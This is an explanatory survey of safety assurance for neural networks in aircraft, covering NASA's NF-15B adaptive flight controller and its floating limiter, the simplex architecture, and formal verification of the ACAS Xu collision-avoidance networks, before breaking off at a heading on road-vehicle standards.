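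Fixed limits can do much more harm in an emergency. In an example from Kurd and colleagues, an aircraft needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision. A surge margin of only 1% may then be acceptable because the collision is the greater danger, but a network with fixed limits would still keep the usual 6.6%. Limits can also become too loose. If the turbine blades suffer unexpected damage, a previously safe temperature may become unsafe. Fixed limits are therefore least reliable in abnormal conditions. This is a serious weakness because Alexander and colleagues assumed that conventional software could already handle normal flight and that adaptive systems would be valuable mainly in abnormal conditions.

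Kurd and colleagues proposed recalculating the limits during flight, though they acknowledged that much work remained. Software would use a detailed model of the engine to predict the risks, identify the most important ones and choose new settings for the controllers. The safety argument would then depend on the model and on the software that sets the limits. Switching from one set of limits to another could also jolt the engine.

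### Beyond a few inputs

Kurd and colleagues also reported that safety engineers could not practically work out the limits for controllers with several inputs. If each input has three ranges (low, medium and high) and every combination needs a rule, five inputs require 243 rules and ten require 59,049. A self-organising map needs fewer rules because it creates them only where it has data, but the engineers must then show that the gaps are safe. Chipperfield and colleagues kept to 18 rules by dividing the work into five separate schedules. This only partly solves the problem for a safety argument, because Kurd and colleagues found that engineers could not consider each adaptive controller independently of the others.

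The problem is far worse with images. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and a rule such as "if pixel 1 is dark and pixel 2 is bright…" means nothing to a reviewer, however clearly it is written. Kurd and Kelly had hoped to use image filters instead of rules for such tasks. A filter is a small calculation that responds to a feature such as an edge, and an engineer can say what it does. But a deep image network combines the results of its early filters through many further layers. Nobody can specify an obstacle in terms of pixels, so the experts also have no initial rules to insert at the start of the W.

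Limits on the output do not help much either. A limit can exclude guide vane positions that are dangerous at a given speed. But an obstacle detector may have only two outputs, "obstacle" and "clear", and "clear" is dangerous only when an obstacle is present. A limit that excluded the dangerous answer would itself have to recognise the obstacle, which is the network's task. York's later method for learned components, AMLAS, does not require a network that engineers can read as rules.

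## NASA's adaptive flight controller and safety envelopes

Kurd and Kelly tested their network in a computer model of an engine, whereas NASA put neural networks into the control loop of a crewed jet, the NF-15B. This was a modified F-15 fighter with canards, small extra wings ahead of the main ones. The Intelligent Flight Control System project flew it from the Dryden Flight Research Center in California and aimed to help pilots keep control after damage or a failure. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues note in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the pilots who have landed badly damaged aircraft were usually both very skilled and very lucky.

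The project is an early and well-documented use of a safety envelope, in which conventional software keeps a learned component's output within limits. The engineers used one because they could not prove that the network would always behave well.

### A network trained before flight

A flight controller uses numbers called stability and control derivatives, which describe how the aircraft responds to its control surfaces. One gives the change in the force that raises or lowers the nose for each degree the tail surfaces move. The values depend on speed and on the aircraft's angle to the airflow, so simulations normally store them in large tables. In the project's first generation, NASA and Boeing trained a network on wind-tunnel data to replace these tables. The controller used the network's output to calculate how strongly to react to errors.

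NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) records 15 flights in spring 1999. *Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System* (Davidson, Bosworth and colleagues, 2003) describes introducing the network in stages. At first the network processed live flight data, but its output went only to recording instruments. Later the controller used the output, and the pilot could quickly switch back to the conventional mode. FlightGlobal reported that the aircraft overshot slightly in pitch and that some pilots found it "a bit sloppy".

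*Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) attributes this to a mistake in the training data. The engineers had trained the network on data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones, which they realised only after the flights. Comparing the network with its training data could not have exposed the mistake, because the network had learned that data correctly.

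When the project resumed in 2001, the team left the mistake in place to see whether a learning system would find it. They added an algorithm that estimated the derivatives from the aircraft's actual motion, and a second network, related to York's self-organising map, that learned how these estimates differed from the original values. In 2003 they flew this system and recorded its corrections without applying them. One correction changed a pitch derivative by more than 50%. In simulation, the corrections improved the predicted handling from Level 2 to Level 1, the best grade on the military's scale.

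### A network that learned in flight

The second generation flew in 2006, with a network that adjusted the controls directly. The controller worked in four steps:

1. A reference model calculated how an aircraft with good handling would respond to the pilot's stick.
2. The controller used a simplified model of the F-15 to work out which surface movements would produce that response.
3. Conventional feedback corrected the difference between the desired and measured motion.
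4. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added a further correction if large errors remained.

Each network was a single weighted sum of its inputs, and the pitch network had only seven weights. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give the rule that changed each weight 80 times a second:

Δw = −G(e·b + L·|e|·w)Δt

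Here e is the error, b is the input attached to the weight, and G sets the speed of learning. The term with L pulls the weight back towards zero so it does not keep growing.

If the left tail surface jams, only the right surface moves when the pilot pulls back on the stick, so the aircraft rolls as well as pitches. Because a roll error now accompanies every pitch command, the product e·b keeps the same sign. The weight that links pitch commands to roll therefore grows until the roll network, which needs no information about what has broken, counters the unwanted motion.

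Learning in operation makes assurance harder. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) describes a fixed network as easier to verify because testers can calculate the output they should expect. A network that keeps learning may no longer be the one they tested. *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) notes that the learning algorithm is usually deterministic, but the damage and flying conditions it learns from are not. Nobody could guarantee that the algorithm would find the best weights within a given time.

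The team also tried to prove stability with Lyapunov methods, which look for a quantity, similar to energy, that shrinks as a system settles. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, cite a proof that the errors and weights stay bounded. But Burken and Larson (2009), in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, call the project's own attempt to use such methods for verification inconclusive. A pilot needs to know that the bound is small enough for the aircraft to survive. Jacklin's presentation suggests the attempt was inconclusive because the theory can't be used to calculate how large the errors might become without a detailed model of the real system.

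### Limits on the network's commands

The team therefore based its safety argument on the equipment around the network. The network ran on a single research computer with no backup, while the conventional controller ran on four redundant channels, with software developed to a stricter class. Burken and Larson assumed that the research computer could fail at any moment and send an extreme command, known as a hardover. The pilots required that any disengagement change vertical acceleration by no more than 2 g and sideways acceleration by no more than 0.5 g.

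One monitor compared the aircraft's motion with fixed limits and returned control to the conventional software if it exceeded any of them. The pilot could select a narrow or a wide set of limits. Larson and colleagues list the values.

| Quantity | Narrow limits | Wide limits |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | −4° to 12° | −4° to 12° |
| Roll rate | ±75° per second | ±300° per second |
| Vertical acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
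| Sideways acceleration | ±0.5 g | ±1 g |
| Speed | Mach 0.55 to 0.95 | Mach 0.55 to 0.95 |
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 ft | 15,000 to 35,000 ft |

In a simulated pitch hardover, this monitor disengaged the network too late. It acted at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, it never disengaged the network, although the sideways acceleration was unacceptable.

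The engineers then designed a "floating limiter", which checked the network's commands before they could move the aircraft. It placed a window around the current command. The command could change at any speed inside the window, which followed it slowly. If the command reached the edge, the limiter held it there, stopped the network's learning and started a timer. If the command stayed at the edge for too long, the conventional controller took over. A command outside a wider, fixed range disengaged the network immediately.

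For example, suppose the pitch window extends 50 units either side of its centre and can move by 50 units per second. A jammed tail might require a correction of 100 units. If the network builds up to this over two seconds, the window moves with the command and the limiter does not intervene. If a fault makes the command jump to 250 units, the limiter lets only about 50 through and disengages the network after a tenth of a second, the delay that the team used for pitch.

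With the floating limiter, the simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g. In another simulation, with the canards already failing, the limiter reduced the peak from 11 g to about 2.5 g. Without it, the predicted load on the forward fuselage was more than twice the design limit.

The team also wanted a monitor for structural loads, because a jammed surface forces the others into unusual positions. Their model was too big for the flight computer's memory, and Bomben and colleagues later judged that it would not have been accurate enough either. For the 2006 flights, the team chose manoeuvres with predicted loads of no more than 70% of the design limit, and engineers on the ground watched the loads during each flight.

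### From simulation to flight

Before each new version flew, the engineers had to show that the software on the aircraft matched the design. They ran the same test inputs through the original design, the program code generated from it, and the research computer connected to a simulated aircraft. Pilots flew the system in a simulator at Dryden. In St. Louis, Boeing connected real flight computers and cockpit displays to a simulated aircraft and injected failures to test whether the computers detected them.

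For a later version of the network, Larson and colleagues also simulated a hardover at every half-second of each manoeuvre used to check loads, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. If any run exceeded 80% of the design load, they flew the manoeuvre only if further analysis with recorded pilot inputs cleared it.

In flight, the pilots first tested the new controller without the network. They then switched on the network with the aircraft working normally, before simulating failures, starting with the mildest. Engaging the full system could take 14 switch and button presses, and the control room approved and confirmed each selection. The pilots had three ways to disengage it. When they evaluated handling in formation, they flew further than usual from the other aircraft in case the system disengaged unexpectedly.

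### Estimating the network's confidence

The floating limiter could detect a suspicious command but not whether the network had finished learning. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues developed a "confidence tool" for this. It works much like the error bars in the Aston guidelines, but updates the range of likely outputs as the network learns. If the uncertainties in the weights are independent, the calculation is:

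σ²(output) = Σ bᵢ²·σᵢ²

Suppose two inputs have values of 2 and 1, and their weights have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. The output's standard deviation is √(0.04 + 0.04), or about 0.28. If a failure doubles both weights' standard deviations, the output's standard deviation also doubles, to about 0.57.

In a simulated canard failure, the range around the network's output was narrow at first, widened sharply after the failure and narrowed again as the network adapted. Jacklin showed a similar result for a jammed tail surface, with high confidence when control errors were small. A wide range could warn a pilot not to manoeuvre hard while the network is still learning. However, the range can also be narrow when the network has settled on weights that make the aircraft unpleasant to fly. Larson and colleagues describe two automatic monitors, neither of which used the tool's output.

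### The simulated failures

In one set of tests, software froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. Pulling the stick then produced more roll than pitch. Two pilots flew in formation and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). The table shows their ratings for precise position-keeping. Pilot B gave separate ratings for pitch and roll when the network was on.

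| Position of frozen surface | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 pitch, 7 roll |
| 2° away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 pitch, 7 roll |
| 4° away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 pitch, 4 roll |

The network generally improved the pitch response. In one of Pilot A's flights it also reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%. But Pilot B twice experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it going.

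Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem to individual weights, which was possible because the network was small. One weight in the pitch network had made the roll response abnormal, and a larger change to a weight in the roll network would have corrected it. That change never happened because the designers had set the network to ignore small errors, so that it would not adapt constantly. The threshold was 120% of the errors seen in moderately aggressive simulated flying, and the errors during the oscillation fell below it.

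The pilots were also learning. Pilot A rated the mildest failure 5 the first time and 3 on a later flight, before the network had been used with that failure. Both pilots began moving the stick diagonally to compensate, apparently without noticing. Their learning left the network less to improve and makes the ratings hard to interpret.

The other failure made the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards responded to the angle of attack. A multiplier of 1 gave the normal response, and a negative multiplier moved the canards the wrong way. The mildest negative settings had less effect than the simulation had predicted, so the team later flew stronger ones. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured how much weaker the control response could get before the aircraft became unstable. The table converts his results from decibels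 to percentages.

| Canard multiplier | Tolerable fall, network off | Tolerable fall, network on |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not flown |

These measurements are the project's best evidence that adaptation could restore a safety margin. But they also show that the weights did not settle, and that repeating a test manoeuvre at −1.5 made the control response even stronger. The stronger response followed the reference model more closely but reduced the margin against rapid oscillations, and could eventually have made the structure vibrate. The learning rule reduced errors without using any measurement of stability to determine when to stop.

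By April 2009, the floating limiter had disengaged the network 14 times. In *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, Bosworth attributed the safety disengagements up to that point to very aggressive flying. The flights therefore show that pilots could work within the limits and return safely to the conventional controller, but the evidence that the limiter would stop a runaway network comes from simulation.

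### The simplex architecture

The F-15's arrangement resembles the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. A simplex system has an advanced controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simpler controller that has been verified, and a switch between them. The switch must act while the simpler controller can still recover. The 10.5 g simulation illustrates the danger of a monitor that waits until the aircraft has already reached a limit.

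A rule for keeping an aircraft above a minimum altitude shows how to calculate the right moment. Suppose that it is descending at v metres per second, and the simple controller can pull up with an upward acceleration of a. Switching takes τ seconds, during which the advanced controller might still push the aircraft down with an acceleration of d. The switch must happen before the height above the minimum falls to:

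h = vτ + ½dτ² + (v + dτ)²/2a

The first two terms are the height lost while switching, and the last is the height lost while pulling up. With τ = 0.5 seconds and both accelerations at 10 m/s², the rule gives these heights:

| Descent rate | Switch at |
|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 17.5 m |
| 50 m/s | 177.5 m |
| 100 m/s | 602.5 m |

Switching at a fixed 100 metres would be far too early in the slow descent and too late in the other two. The calculated rule can be applied without knowing how the advanced controller works, but the switch, the sensors and the simple controller must all be trustworthy.

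### Later flights and current use

NASA continued this research on an F/A-18 and completed its adaptive control flights in January 2011. Runtime monitoring then became more widely used than learning in flight. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which predicts the aircraft's path and takes over from the pilot if a crash is imminent. In 2017, the standards body ASTM published F3269, a practice for bounding the behavior of complex functions on drones. A 2021 revision extended it to other aircraft.

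In 2022 and 2023, the US research agency DARPA and the Air Force flew machine-learning agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16, including in mock dogfights against a crewed fighter. The developers changed the software between flights. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. In 2025, Saab and the defence company Helsing flew an AI agent on a Gripen E fighter, also with a safety pilot. As of 2026, civil aviation regulators still approve only models that are fixed before they enter service, so a controller that learns in flight, as the F-15's did, remains experimental.

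### Are the limits right, and what do they cost?

Critics of safety envelopes object that safe limits are hard to define, and the F-15's floating limiter is an example. It needed different settings for each axis and for each type and size of failure. The engineers could provide these because they had chosen the failures themselves, but after real damage nobody would know which settings to use. Bomben and colleagues admitted that the amount of tuning the controller itself had needed "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

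When the fallback's abilities are known, engineers can calculate limits from the physics of the aircraft without analysing the network, and the limits do not have to be exact if they err on the safe side. But if damage halves the upward acceleration in the example above, the aircraft descending at 50 m/s needs about 329 metres to recover, and a switch set at 177.5 metres acts too late. The F-15 tests avoided this problem because the failures were simulated and disengaging gave the pilot back an undamaged aircraft.

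The other objection, which also applied to York's network, is that cautious limits waste performance. On the F-15, one pitch weight repeatedly reached its limit, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes thought a higher limit might have improved the response. The floating limiter also sometimes interrupted aggressive flying. Designers can recover some lost performance by making the limits depend on the situation, as the floating window and the calculated switching height do. They can also relax limits as evidence accumulates. The F-15's weight limits, for example, were meant for initial tests. But wider limits leave less room for error in the model used to set them, so designers need better evidence about the aircraft, the network or both.

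## ACAS Xu and the formal verification of neural networks

NASA's engineers limited their network's commands because they could not prove how the network would behave. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University produced such proofs for a set of small networks. They used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs that no one has tested.

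The neural networks came from research on ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. Developers of verification methods still use these networks as a standard test.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems meant to replace the system that large airliners carry today, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, ACAS Xu takes in seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It then advises a weak turn of 1.5° per second or a strong turn of 3° per second, to the left or right, or reports that the unmanned aircraft is clear of conflict.

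The developers calculated a score for each advisory in advance and stored the scores in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table took up more than 2 GB, which was a concern because certified aircraft computers have little memory. Researchers therefore trained a neural network to approximate the scores. To reduce the running time, they divided the table by the previous advisory (five options) and the time until loss of vertical separation (nine values), and trained a small network for each of the 45 combinations.

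Each network has five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons, and five outputs, which are the scores for the five advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. A network of this size has about 13,000 weights, so all 45 networks fit into less than 3 MB. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation and ran about as fast as a table lookup.

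These networks are a research prototype, trained on an early version of the ACAS Xu table. The versions of ACAS X that regulators have approved use tables, so a flaw in the networks is not a flaw in approved equipment. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes shrinking the table without a network, by storing it as a chart of yes-or-no questions. If that works well enough, using a network for ACAS Xu would fail Kurd and Kelly's condition that developers use one only where conventional software cannot offer the same advantages.

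The networks suited verification research because they were small but had a realistic safety-critical purpose, and because the table showed what they were supposed to do. Their inputs were also physical quantities, so an engineer could write a requirement such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, advise a turn" as limits on a few numbers. Developers had tested collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for a network, whose inputs vary continuously.

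### Turning a property into constraints

The neurons in these networks use a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the common function that replaces negative sums with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how verification works:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2

Suppose that safety requires y never to exceed 1. The verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the requirement. It would have to satisfy all of these constraints at once:

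- 0 ≤ x ≤ 2
- p = ReLU(x)
- q = ReLU(x − 1)
- y = p − q
- y > 1

Without the two ReLU constraints, this would be a set of linear equations and inequalities, which the long-established simplex method solves efficiently. Each ReLU has two linear cases. If its input is positive, it is active and outputs that input. If its input is negative, it is inactive and outputs zero. The first ReLU in the example is always active because x is never negative, so only the second ReLU's two cases need to be checked.

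| Second ReLU | Range of x | Output | Can y exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 0 to 1 | y = x − 0 = x | No |
| Active | 1 to 2 | y = x − (x − 1) = 1 | No |

Neither case contains a counterexample, so y ≤ 1 holds for every x in the range. The same method would work in principle on an ACAS Xu network, but its 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### How Reluplex searches

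Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex, which extends the simplex method and avoids most of these combinations. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables whose values can temporarily violate the ReLU function, and corrects the violations one at a time.

In the example, the solver might start with x = 0 and set p to 1.5 to make y large enough. Now p no longer matches ReLU(x), so the solver raises x to 1.5. But then q must be 0.5, which lowers y to 1. Raising p to 2 restores y but requires x = 2, which raises q to 1 and lowers y again. The next repair would need x = 2.5, which is outside the allowed range.

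When Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into the active and inactive cases and searches each separately. It also keeps tightening the limits on every variable, which often shows that a ReLU can only be in one case. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often sufficient to settle all the others. If a branch leads to a contradiction, Reluplex identifies the earlier choice that caused it and returns directly to that point.

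Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about two of the networks. Each problem had a solution. With a limit of four hours per problem, the best of the other solvers solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one of them.

No method is likely to be fast on every network, because the verification problem is NP-complete. It belongs to the class NP because a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. It is also at least as hard as any other problem in NP, because a network can represent 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem.

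In 3-SAT, the task is to set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause, such as "A or B or not C", is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can calculate whether a clause with the terms a, b and c is true:

clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

The result is 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 otherwise. To represent "not C", the network uses 1 − C. It then adds up the results for all n clauses. The total can reach n exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Computer scientists widely believe that no such method exists. However, NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases and is little guide to how long a particular network will take to verify.

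### What Reluplex found

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on most of the 45 networks and others on just one. The table shows six of them.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
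| If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network never reports "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | – |
| With a large vertical separation after a "weak left" advisory, the network continues it or reports "clear of conflict" | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours |

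The last violation was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had also shown the discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. The team judged the 35 violations of the second property acceptable. They occurred because the networks tended strongly to repeat their previous advisory, and so sometimes continued a turn when the intruder was already far away. That requirement was wrong, and the proof method could not have detected this because it takes the requirement as given.

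Katz and colleagues also tested robustness by checking whether small changes to an input could change the advisory. For one input, they proved in six seconds that changing any of its values by up to 0.01 would not affect the advisory, but the proof for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours.

Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. It monitored the accumulated rounding error and corrected it if it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not strictly guarantee the results.

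### Over-approximation

Later tools were faster because they calculated limits on a network's output instead of its exact values. The simplest method uses intervals. In the two-ReLU example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second interval from the first places y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2, although its true range is 0 to 1.

This is an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly others. Here it is too large because the calculation ignores that both ReLUs receive the same x. The first can reach 2 only when the second is at 1. If the requirement were y ≤ 3, the intervals would prove it. They cannot settle whether y ≤ 1, because the network might not be able to produce the values between 1 and 2.

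*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes a verifier as sound if every property it reports as proved really holds, and complete if it always reaches a correct answer. Interval calculation is sound but incomplete.

A tighter method encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output satisfies:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

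The lower line is valid for any α between 0 and 1, so the verifier can choose the value that works best. In the example, z = x − 1, and the lower line gives y ≤ x − α(x − 1). This limits y to at most 2 for α = 0, 1.5 for α = 0.5, and 1 for α = 1. Choosing α = 1 proves the requirement without splitting into cases, because the bound is still written in terms of x and the x terms cancel.

In a large network, even the best linear bounds usually leave a gap between the calculated limits and the true range of outputs. The verifier then uses a method called branch and bound. It splits a ReLU or the input range into two parts, calculates new limits for each, and continues until it has proved the property, found a counterexample or run out of time. Graphics processors can calculate the limits for many parts at once, which accounts for much of the progress since Reluplex.

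### The verification competitions

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines branch and bound with linear bounds, won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that it solved 2,575 instances in the main track, ahead of 2,437 for the next tool. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%). The main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24 between the two competitions, so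 the difference between the totals does not measure a year's progress.

The table shows the best result in 2026 for six of these sets.

| Task | Weights per network | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
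| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| Photographs, VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the limit of 116 seconds each, and the winner often needed only about two seconds. In 2017 some of the same properties had taken hours. How hard a network is to verify does not depend only on its size. VGGNet-16 has about 10,000 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network, but some of its properties were easier to verify because they allowed only one pixel to change. The traffic-sign networks were much smaller than VGGNet-16, yet no tool proved any of their properties.

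The aircraft-part networks estimate how long a part will last. Collins Aerospace supplied them because it expects to need evidence of correctness and robustness to get learned components approved. Aviation authorities are still working out what evidence to accept, and *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes uncertainty over how to certify these components.

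A developer who uses a proof as safety evidence also has to trust the program that produced it. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or invalid answer in the main track. α,β-CROWN gave one, while NeuralSAT, another leading tool, gave 94. In 2025, the organisers found that some counterexamples broke a property on one computer but not on another because the computers rounded numbers differently.

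The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. In a set of 200 problems on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, a tool called ACT reported proving every property. The overall winner proved 123. ACT may have been better at this task, but the set's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples and warned that the set might not expose unsound tools. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

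These checks matter more as AI begins to write the verifiers. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Vibecheck solved 3,108 instances without a recorded error.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

The properties in these competitions mostly concern a single run of a network, but avoiding a collision takes many runs. ACAS Xu starts to act when the aircraft are 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart. If each flies towards the other at 1,200 feet per second, they meet after about 25 seconds, during which the system issues about 25 advisories. Every advisory could satisfy all the requirements in the table above and the aircraft could still collide, for instance if the system kept switching between left and right.

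A closed-loop analysis therefore includes the motion of the aircraft as well as the network. Many such studies use reachability analysis, which calculates all the positions the aircraft could reach from a given set of starting points. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) applies it to two other collision-avoidance systems, one advising vertical manoeuvres and the other turns. Over-approximation is a bigger problem in closed-loop analysis because each second of flight starts from a set that is already too large, so the errors can build up.

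*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) applied this method to ACAS Xu. The analysis divided the possible starting states into cells and tried to prove each one safe, splitting a cell up to twice if the proof failed. In about 12 days, it proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states. Some of the other 9.7% might lead to real collisions, or the approximation might only have been too loose to prove them safe. The study suggests switching to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in one of these states, which would make the network part of a simplex architecture.

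Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from the collisions instead. They made assumptions that favoured the system: its sensors were perfect, the drone followed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. They also rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before giving them to the network. The network then had only a limited number of different inputs, and they could simply run it on each one. Their method had four steps:

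1. Divide all the collision states, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, into small cells.
2. For each cell and each advisory, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states and keep only the ones in which they would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat from the remaining states until none are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart.

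If no states are left, the cell is safe. If the path leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, an ordinary encounter can end in a collision. Bak and Tran found such paths and refined the grid until they had examples in which the original networks, without rounding, also allowed a collision. They could prove the rounded system safe only with tighter limits on the drone's speed.

The networks had matched the table in simulation and satisfied most of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked, but they could cause a collision in ideal conditions. Bak and Tran's result applies to the prototype networks and does not show that the table has the same flaw. A real encounter would also involve sensor errors, delays and an intruder that turns.

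### Properties that nobody can write down

ACAS Xu receives the distance to the intruder aircraft as a number, whereas a camera-based system receives pixels, and nobody can define a pedestrian or a runway obstacle in terms of pixels. Without such a definition, the requirement that a driverless car's network detect every pedestrian cannot be stated mathematically, so a verifier cannot prove that the network meets it.

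Researchers usually prove robustness instead. They take one photograph x that a person has labelled, choose a small number ε, and ask whether the network gives the same label to every image x′ that satisfies:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

If ε is 1/255, each pixel value can change by at most 1, up or down, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷² images, all of which look the same to a person. If a pedestrian in the image moves a pace to the side, many pixels change by far more than ε, and the proof does not cover the new image.

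This kind of robustness is still useful. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a photograph of a red traffic light that a network classified as green after one pixel changed. A robustness proof would rule out such failures near the photographs that the developer checked. But this robustness can be hard to achieve. Ladner and colleagues give figures for image networks that developers had trained to make such proofs easier. One network classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness to changes of 2/255 for 66.0%. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

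Other properties describe changes that could happen in the real world, but the changes are often tiny. In one set of problems from the 2026 competition, the camera moves, and the best tools solved 99 of 100 instances. The movements were of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 50 km/h travels in less than a millionth of a second.

Adding a second network that generates the images makes it possible to state stronger properties. Another set of problems uses a generator that takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. The verifier can then check whether an image network estimates the distance correctly over a range of inputs. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 instances and found violations in 12. However, a proof applies only to images that the generator can draw, and the developer still has to show that these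 represent what a real camera would see.

A developer can also verify a later part of the system, where the inputs have a clear meaning again. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2018) studied a network that predicts motion on a highway, and wanted to guarantee that it would never suggest moving into the right lane while another vehicle was there. This property is easy to state if the network receives the positions of nearby vehicles as numbers. In a car that relies on cameras, those numbers come from an image network, and the proof does not prevent a collision if the image network misses the vehicle on the right.

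## Road-vehicle standards from ISO 26262 to ISO/PAS 8800

A neural network that detects vehicles in camera images can miss one even when nothing in the car is broken. The main safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, does not cover such misses because the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote it to deal with faults. In 2019 ISO published separate guidance, ISO/PAS 21448, for systems that work as designed but not well enough to be safe. In 2024 it published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers learned components and their training data.

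### Safety as the absence of faults

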